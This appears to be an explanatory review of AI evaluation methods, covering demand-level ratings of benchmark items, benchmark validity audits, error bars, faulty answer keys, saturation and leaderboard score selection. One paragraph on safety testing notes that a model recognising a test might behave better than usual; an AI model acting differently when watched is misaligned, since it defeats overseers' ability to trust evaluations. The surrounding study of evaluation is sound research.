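There is much stronger evidence for a broad tendency to do well or badly across benchmarks than for any particular list of narrower abilities. The broad tendency appears in several large collections of models and partly remains after correcting for model size and release date, while the number of narrower factors and what they seem to measure vary from study to study. Adding more models to the analysis won't show which abilities a question requires, so some researchers rate the questions themselves, which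 lets them estimate a model's abilities without comparing it with other models.

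## Rating what each question demands

A teacher can judge much of what a question demands before any pupil has tried it. Suppose Miranda enlarges a picture that is 4 cm wide and 6 cm long without changing its proportions, and the new picture is 10 cm wide. Working out the new length takes some school mathematics and a little reading, but no medical knowledge and no insight into Miranda's state of mind. If every item in a test were rated this way, a model's own right and wrong answers would show how much of each ability it has.

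ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a collection of 16,108 items with such ratings, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks appeared at AI conferences in 2024, and models at GPT-4's level scored below 75% on them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced ADeLe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and Nature published a revised version of the study in 2026. Lexin Zhou had also led the 2024 study of models' errors on easy questions, and co-author Hernández-Orallo had long argued for testing abilities instead of tasks.

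### Eighteen scales and a measure of guessing

Each item has a level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ on 18 scales.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
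| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, including medicine and law; natural sciences; formal sciences, such as mathematics; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The last two scales measure what makes an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared online or in textbooks. A model may solve an item with low atypicality from memory. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. A pupil who gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten out of ten right only about 60% of the time, so an exercise that requires all ten is harder than a single addition, even though each sum is equally easy.

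A nineteenth scale, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. It is 75 for a question with four options and close to 100 for a good open question.

Each of the 18 demand scales has a written guide that describes every level and gives three examples of it. The knowledge levels correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues adopted a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, or about one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4.

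Zhou and colleagues took this rule from education statistics and extended it to the other scales, where it can be badly wrong. In one of their examples, a classic false-belief story, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look. They suggest this might be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most children can answer it by age five. The levels are therefore more trustworthy for ranking questions by difficulty within one scale than for comparing logic with social understanding.

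Written levels have the advantage of staying the same when the test takers change. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which adopts the 18 scales, calls this approach criterion-referenced and contrasts it with item response theory, which estimates difficulty from test takers' answers.

### Ratings by a language model

The whole collection needed 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on a single scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. GPT-4o rated the items instead. For each rating, it received one item and the guide for one scale, then reasoned step by step before giving a level.

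To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. Zhou and colleagues compared the results with GPT-4o's using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for ratings as scattered as random ones. Agreement averaged 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.83 among the people before discussion.

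This is good agreement by the usual standard of 0.7, but the index penalises small differences only lightly. On a scale with six levels, two raters who always differed by exactly one level would score about 0.83. Some disagreements were larger. The people rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 0 for applied sciences, presumably because it is about natural science, while GPT-4o rated it at level 4. All five people also co-wrote the study, so the check doesn't show whether outsiders would read the guides the same way.

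The choice of GPT-4o as the rater seems to matter less. In the Nature version, DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human raters' almost as well (0.83) and were about as useful for predicting models' answers. Changing the order of the options in 200 multiple-choice questions barely affected GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models in the study, even when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, which suggests that this wasn't because GPT-4o had rated the questions itself.

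### From success curves to an ability profile

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues select the items on which no other demand is rated higher. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level of demand for natural science and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. A model with an ability of 4 should solve about half the items at level 4, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

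Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, solved 62% of the 3,785 items selected for natural science, and its ability was 4.3. If a tester added 500 more copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the model's average would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because it would solve the same share of items at each level and the fit gives equal weight to levels with plenty of items. Zhou and colleagues draw this distinction between ability and performance.

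A model's abilities on all the scales form its ability profile, which testers can compare with the demands of a new item. In the study's example, the model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales, and the item has demands (0, 4, 1, 0).

| Scale | Model's ability | Item's demand | Ability minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 |

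The item's demand for the second ability is two levels above what the model has, so Zhou and colleagues predict that the model will fail and attribute the failure to that gap. To confirm this explanation, a tester would have to rewrite the item to require less of the second ability, without changing its other demands, and check that the model then succeeds.

The prediction also assumes that the item needs every one of these abilities. Zhou and colleagues offer a simple formula that makes a different assumption. It uses the Rasch model, with the item's demand in place of its difficulty, to turn each difference into a probability, then averages the results. The four differences give 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their geometric mean, one of the averages that the study tried, is 0.52, which gives the model about an even chance. If success required meeting all four demands independently, the probability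 would be the product, 0.07. Neither answer is right for every item, because strength in one ability only sometimes makes up for weakness in another. Someone can recognise a friend by face or by voice, but a pupil who can't read the question about Miranda can't make up for that with good arithmetic.

The profiles also may not isolate a single demand. An item at level 4 for natural science may also be at level 4 for logic, so either demand could cause a wrong answer. The selection rule allows the other demands to rise along with the one of interest, so part of every curve may reflect items getting harder in general. The supplement to the Nature version acknowledges that the curves depend on how the demands correlate in this collection.

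The second weakness is that the ability scores of strong models depend heavily on an assumption. The collection has no items above level 5+, so Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give this point half the weight in fitting the curve. A model that solves most items at level 5 gets an ability above 5, but a difference between 6 and 7 means much less than one between 3 and 4.

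The broad patterns are more believable. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The last result is based on only about 300 items.

### What exams and benchmarks demand

The ratings can also show what a test measures before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues look for two properties. A test is sensitive to an ability if its items demand a wide range of levels of it, so that it can separate weak, middling and strong models. It is specific if its items demand little else. (Doctors use the same words for how well a test detects a disease and how well it clears healthy people.)

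Several of the 20 benchmarks came from AGIEval, a collection of official exams that Zhong and colleagues built. The 203 questions labelled GRE and GMAT, after the graduate admission tests, made low demands on every scale, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that they may be too easy. They were all mathematics questions, so the finding doesn't help to explain GPT-4's nearly perfect score on the verbal part of the GRE.

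The civil service exam's 408 items are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also demand considerable competence on most of the other scales, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model could fail such an item because it misread a long passage or lacked some piece of knowledge. By the study's logic, though, an extra demand only matters if it is near or above the model's ability. The exam may therefore be a good test of logic for a model that reads well enough and has the necessary knowledge, even if it is too unspecific for a weaker model.

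The Nature version extends the analysis to other benchmarks that people cite as evidence that models can or cannot reason.

| Benchmark | Reasoning demands | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | Around level 1 | Low |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Low | Low |
| MATH500 (contest mathematics) | Mostly levels 2–3 | Some knowledge of formal mathematics |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | Around level 3 | Very high knowledge demands |
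| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Mostly levels 4–5 | High knowledge demands, volume and atypicality |

A model can therefore get almost everything right on GSM8K and almost nothing right on olympiad proofs without contradiction. One small DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easier half of the OlymMATH benchmark and 13.3% on the harder half. Questions in the easier half were mostly rated around level 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and the harder half had more questions at level 4. If the model's ability lies between those levels, its success curve would predict a large drop.

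Some tests become harder without demanding much more reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study, gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi and added discs until the models failed. Many people took the failures as proof that the models could not reason. According to Zhou and colleagues, adding discs mostly increases the amount of work, while the reasoning demands stay around levels 2 to 4. This is plausible, but keeping a long plan free of errors may be part of reasoning, and a rating scale can't settle where the boundary lies.

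### Predicting single answers

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which items a model will get wrong. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program, which they call an assessor, on each item's 19 ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It estimates the model's chance of success on items that were not in the assessor's training data.

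They judged the predictions with two measures. One is AUROC, which measures how well an assessor separates successes from failures. It is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Suppose the assessor gave three solved items chances of 90%, 70% and 40%, and two failed items 60% and 20%. There are six ways to pair a solved item with a failed one, and the solved item has the higher chance in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

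An assessor is well calibrated when its predicted chances match the model's actual success rates, so that the model solves about 80% of the items given an 80% chance. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares. An assessor can do well on either calibration or AUROC and badly on the other. For example, if it gave every item the model's average score as its chance, it would be well calibrated on familiar material but would have an AUROC of only 0.5.

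Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks excluded from training, and on whole benchmarks excluded from training. They mainly compared the assessors with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. The averages below give more weight to the stronger of the 15 models.

| Basis of the prediction | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
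|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model did, but they were much better calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point compared with 4. On new benchmarks, the ratings did better on both measures, with a calibration error of 4 points compared with 12. The assessor trained in about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, although producing the ratings also required resources.

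For the last row of the table, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating predicted success about as well as the fine-tuned model did. Most of the ability to predict success on unfamiliar material therefore seems to come from a general sense of difficulty, and the detailed scales add a useful but modest amount. Six of the scales do nearly as well as all 19, so good predictions are weak evidence that there are 18 separate demands.

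These results are even weaker evidence for the ability profiles, because the assessor learns directly from ratings and answers and never uses the profiles. The averaging formula does use them, and its best AUROC was 0.76, even though the abilities came from the same collection of items. That is better than a single overall difficulty rating but well below the trained assessor.

The scales do outperform other ready-made lists. Ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals from recall to evaluation, reached only 0.66 on familiar tasks. But some of the 18 scales have little support so far. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at items where a given demand was at least as high as all the others, models failed more often as that demand rose, on every scale except spatial reasoning. They attribute the exception to a shortage of suitable items, which could be tested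 by adding more spatial items.

### Stronger models and harder items

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones. OpenAI's o1, the best of the group and the most like today's models, solved 84% of the items even though Zhou and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. On benchmarks that the assessor had not seen, its AUROC for o1 fell to 0.71, so the ratings had almost no advantage over the fine-tuned model, which scored 0.70.

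Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of very hard items. Among items where no other demand is higher than the one being counted, 1,390 are at level 5+ for applied sciences, but only 13 for modelling other minds and one for verbal expression.

The team's data cleaning may have made the shortage worse. The team used GPT-4o to check whether the official answers were accurate, and removed items it marked as surely wrong. A person who reviewed 50 of these verdicts agreed with 32%, disagreed with 6%, and could not tell for the other 62%. Some of the discarded items may have had correct answers but been too hard for GPT-4o.

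Zhou and colleagues propose a second guide that would sort items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Existing ratings below 5 would stay the same, so researchers could still compare old models with new ones. But people would find the new ratings hard to check, since the five raters already had trouble with items beyond their expertise.

The collection is also limited to text questions with an objective answer that a language model can mark. It leaves out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, including most work like drafting a legal memo. Researchers had used an earlier version of the ability scales to record whether tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases required each ability, but not how much of it. Now that the scales have levels, an employer could use them to compare a job's demands with a model's profile, but would still need to check that prediction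 against the model's actual work.

### From abilities to tendencies

A model that is able to do a task can still do it badly because it is, for example, too cautious or too eager to agree with the user. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to such tendencies, which researchers call propensities. It also uses the demand ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model responds.

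Tendencies need a different kind of curve from abilities. More ability never hurts on these scales, so the chance of success only falls as demands rise above it. But too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. Zhou and colleagues had warned that scales for tendencies might not run in one direction, as with personality traits, where the extremes are generally bad. An assistant that never asks what a vague request means will often do the wrong job, while one that asks about every detail will get little done. The chance of success should be highest somewhere in between, at a point that depends on the task. For example, a surgeon's assistant should ask more often than a program that suggests film titles.

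*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a co-author of the ADeLe study, describes this extension as especially promising for safety testing. It could help testers judge whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, and whether safeguards would hold if it did not. However, a model that recognises such a test might behave better than usual, and a profile based on its answers would then describe only how it behaves when tested.

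## Audits of benchmarks and leaderboards

Rating what a question demands helps little if its official answer is wrong. Researchers have found many wrong or doubtful answers in well-known benchmarks. They have also checked how benchmark makers define what they measure, whether they report error bars, and how results are chosen for leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

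For their review, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out most of these, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a form about what the benchmark measured, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

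Two people reviewed the same 46 papers as a check. Their average kappa, an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.524. That means they agreed about 76% of the time on a question with two possible answers and about 64% of the time on one with four. The shares below are therefore rough.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The makers defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
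| The definition was contested (among benchmarks that had one) | 47.8% |
| Some items came from human exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Some items came from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| The makers gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The makers compared models with people | 32.4% |
| The makers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first two rows imply that about 59% of the benchmarks had either no definition or a contested one. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. There is no agreed definition of "harmlessness", for example, so a benchmark's makers can only state which one they chose. The lack of statistical tests, shown in the last row, is harder to excuse because they take almost no effort to run.

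The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. It records what the papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers gave no evidence that it is.

### GSM8K redesigned

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

| Recommendation | GSM8K as published | Possible change |
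|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Arithmetic word problems that test informal reasoning and need both reading and logic | Rate how much reading and logic each problem demands |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Problems also need arithmetic, so the makers gave their own model a calculator | Accept an expression as the answer and let the scoring program calculate it |
| Choose representative items | Writers started from varied prompts, and people checked the problems | Add reworded versions |
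| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All problems were new | None needed |
| Prepare for contamination | All problems are public | Add a canary string and keep some problems secret |
| Compare models statistically | The makers reported several runs with standard deviations | None needed |
| Analyse errors | No analysis | Sort wrong answers by cause |
| Justify construct validity | The makers explained how the set differs from earlier ones | Explain how word problems relate to reasoning in general |

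On the redesigned test, a model could answer the question about Maria's rolls with "4 × 12 × 7", so a multiplication error would no longer lower its score. If it wrote "4 × 12" instead, the error analysis would show that it had missed the word "week". Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but its makers should say more about how it relates to logical reasoning.

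The review shows how often researchers follow the recommended practices, but it doesn't test whether following them makes scores more valid. Researchers can meet several of the recommendations just by writing an explanation, which the makers of a poor benchmark can do too. Evidence that scores predict results outside the benchmark would be more convincing than a completed checklist.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for people who run existing benchmarks. It follows the order of their work, from setting an objective and choosing a benchmark to running it and reporting the results. Bean and colleagues mainly advise people who build benchmarks, but both they and NIST recommend that testers state what they want to know before they measure it and report how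 uncertain the answer is.

### Error bars

Suppose model A gets 80% on a test of 1,000 questions and model B gets 78%. Treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by 2 points with a standard error of 1.8, which could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions, so only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. If b is the number that only A got right, c the number that only B got right, and n the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

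SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

| | Only A right | Only B right | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with similar errors | 40 | 20 | 2 points | 0.8 points |
| Models with different errors | 110 | 90 | 2 points | 1.4 points |

In the first row the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence that A is better on questions like these, but in the second it is only 1.4. A reader who sees only "80%" and "78%" can't tell which row applies, so testers would need to publish each model's answer to every question.

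Another NIST report from 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A model that gets the same 80 of 100 questions right on every run has an accuracy of exactly 80% on that benchmark. But as an estimate of the model's accuracy on similar questions, that score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and rerunning the test won't reduce it.

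### Wrong official answers

Neither calculation allows for mistakes in the answer key. Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, 100 in each subject, and published the results as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

Errors in an answer key limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly, as faulty tasks did on SWE-bench Verified. If 6.5% of the official answers were wrong, a model could score above 93.5% only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

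Wrong answer keys can also make the weaker of two models rank first. Suppose 6.5% of a test's questions have wrong keys. Model A gets 98% of the sound questions right and gives the true answer to every faulty one, so it scores 0.98 × 93.5, or 91.6%. Model B gets only 95% of the sound questions right but has memorised the official answers to half of the faulty ones. It scores 0.95 × 93.5 + 3.25, or 92.1%, and ranks above A.

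Hard benchmarks tend to have more wrong answers in their answer keys because their makers look for questions that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, meant to be too hard for the models of the time. Under the instructions included in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reviewers were to discard exact-match questions that a model had got right. They were also to check whether the answer made sense, but could skip this if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

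Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and a filter keeps only the questions that models get wrong. If models can solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. Nearly all 50 faulty questions also remain, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about a third.

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts check the whole exam with help from language models. They accepted 668 questions as published, repaired 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

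One of the faulty questions was about speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the proposals would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations. In theory, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the model accepts every proposal.

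Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text questions before and after the corrections, and their main results table gives scores for seven. The last two columns include only questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
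| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These models are no longer the latest, but the table shows how much a faulty answer key can affect scores. For most of them, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the repaired ones, which suggests that about a quarter of the text questions had a fault that affected scoring. The other repairs probably concerned only the official explanations, so the 1,143 repaired questions probably did not all have wrong answers.

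The corrections raised every score by 8 to 12 points but hardly changed the overall order. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. That lead may be due to chance, since even 650 questions would give each score a standard error of about 2 points. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Language models also helped to propose and check the repairs, so the corrected key may favour the answers that models tend to give.

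### Finding the faulty questions

Having experts check every question is too expensive, so researchers look for questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong for 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved.

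One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and output. The official answer was that both fall, but all 12 models answered that only net exports fall. Economics textbooks teach the models' answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with the answer key is a reliable sign of a fault, but most faults don't produce it. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 wrong keys already in MMLU-Redux. In the other cases, some models had presumably made the same mistake as the key, learned its wrong answer, or chosen different answers from one another.

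Faults are most common among the questions that every model fails. In a study of medical benchmarks, *From Small to Large* (2026), all 12 models missed the same 107 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. It also faulted 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. Faults in these questions matter more for a close ranking. No doctor checked Claude's verdicts. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in questions about images. Of all the questions, 13% were ones where at most three of ten people gave the official answer, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed.

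Official exams seem to have much more reliable answer keys. Taiwanese exam boards sometimes reuse questions, and *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports that the official answers to these repeated questions agree across years 99.91% of the time. An exam board can repeat its own mistake, so this measures consistency rather than accuracy. Still, thousands of candidates have a reason to complain about a wrong key, an advantage few benchmarks have.

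### The saturation index

A benchmark with a perfect key can still stop being useful when the best models all score high and close together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They mostly chose tests that appeared in at least five of the developers' own reports, and added others to cover more languages and formats. For each one, they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and calculated

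SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

where m is the effective number of items. The index S is close to 1 when the gap between the top models is small compared with the expected noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large.

Take a benchmark with 10,000 items, a best score of 0.92 and a fifth-best score of 0.90. The result depends almost entirely on m.

| Effective number of items (m) | SE | R | Index S |
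|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 4.9 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

A standard calculation would use the full number of items, 10,000, and show a clear difference between the two models. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of that number, 100, and count any index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. They explain that their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated. A larger standard error has some justification, because leaderboard scores often come from different test set-ups and similar items don't provide independent evidence. But neither reason justifies using the square root in particular.

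By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. That count depends on the choice of m. When the team used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index also ignores how high the scores are. If five models all scored 30% on a benchmark, it would get a high index even though models could still improve on it a lot. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

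Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% had a high index, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. This difference was not statistically significant on its own. When the team analysed all the properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. But the index itself includes the number of items, so a larger test tends to get a lower value automatically.

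The study found no benefit from keeping test items private, but only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%, which is too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Private items may also prevent leaks even if they do not slow saturation.

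Saturation can be good news, because if every leading model passes a valid test, the models can probably do what it tests. In other cases, stricter scoring can separate the models again, which is useful to someone who needs reliable answers. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of four closely related easy questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. If errors on single answers were unrelated, the group scores would be about as low, between 85% and 92%.

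Testers also replace old benchmarks. The ranking company Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. Its current index, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, uses a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how quickly a very hard benchmark can approach saturation. Its problems are original and mostly secret, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with outcomes. He had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

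In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, repairing 135 and removing 12. If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the old version, so scores from before and after June are not comparable. Models could help find the mistakes only after they had become very good at these problems.

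A score of 94% leaves only 6 points for improvement. The main set has 285 private problems, so the standard error of such a score is about 1.4 points. Two models would have to differ by about 4 points for a simple comparison to tell them apart.

Tier 4, a separate set of the hardest problems, is even smaller. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September 2026. This means that every problem has been solved at least once by some model, which is easier than one model solving them all in a single run.

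OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, so it can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems the company has seen.

Epoch AI has since built a test without an answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The test therefore can't contain wrong official answers, though someone could still mistranslate a problem into Lean. Epoch AI also audits other organisations' tests in a project called Benchmark Reviews, which *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) announced in October.

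### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate scores by publishing only the best ones. On Arena, a model-ranking site, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

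Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and the votes give each rating a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points above the true value by luck alone. If the versions differ in quality, the company also finds a better model, which is a legitimate reason to test several.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. A company with more data can train its models to suit Arena's users. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

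Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that it wasn't unfair if one company chose to submit more versions than another. They also disputed the study's simulations and its figures for open models. Letting every developer test privately does not resolve the statistical objection, because picking the luckiest version still inflates its rating. Ratings based only on votes cast after a model's release would remove this advantage, and publishing the number of versions tested would let readers adjust for it.

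Developers have similar freedom on ordinary benchmarks, since they choose which tests to report and how to run them. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses a week in September 2026 when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. From the published coding scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appeared to beat GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. But the companies had given too little information about prompts, tools and scoring for a fair comparison.

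### Good rankings from poor measures

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the studies of equal practice, accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but thinks they can still rank models well. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that the main scientific result of a benchmark is its ranking of models, because the scores themselves don't carry over from one test to another.

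His evidence comes from image-recognition programs. Programs that did better on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled pictures, also did better on many other sets, even though about a decade of competition on ImageNet should have encouraged researchers to fit their programs to its peculiarities. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size, and trained the main designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

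The corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam fits this pattern, since scores rose a lot while the overall ranking of models barely changed. A developer choosing between two designs may need only the ranking, in which case it matters less whether the test measures reasoning or any other specific ability.

Hardt explains that this works less well for language models because they learn from different and mostly undisclosed text, whereas the image programs learned from the same pictures. A weaker language model can therefore rank higher because it had more practice. Wang and Heckel found that models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, until every model was given the same kind of practice.

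Rankings that combine several tests have another problem. The table shows an invented example, with the places of two strong models (A and B) and two weak ones (C and D) on three tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (only A and B compared) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B (only A and B compared) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A (all four compared) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
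| B (all four compared) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
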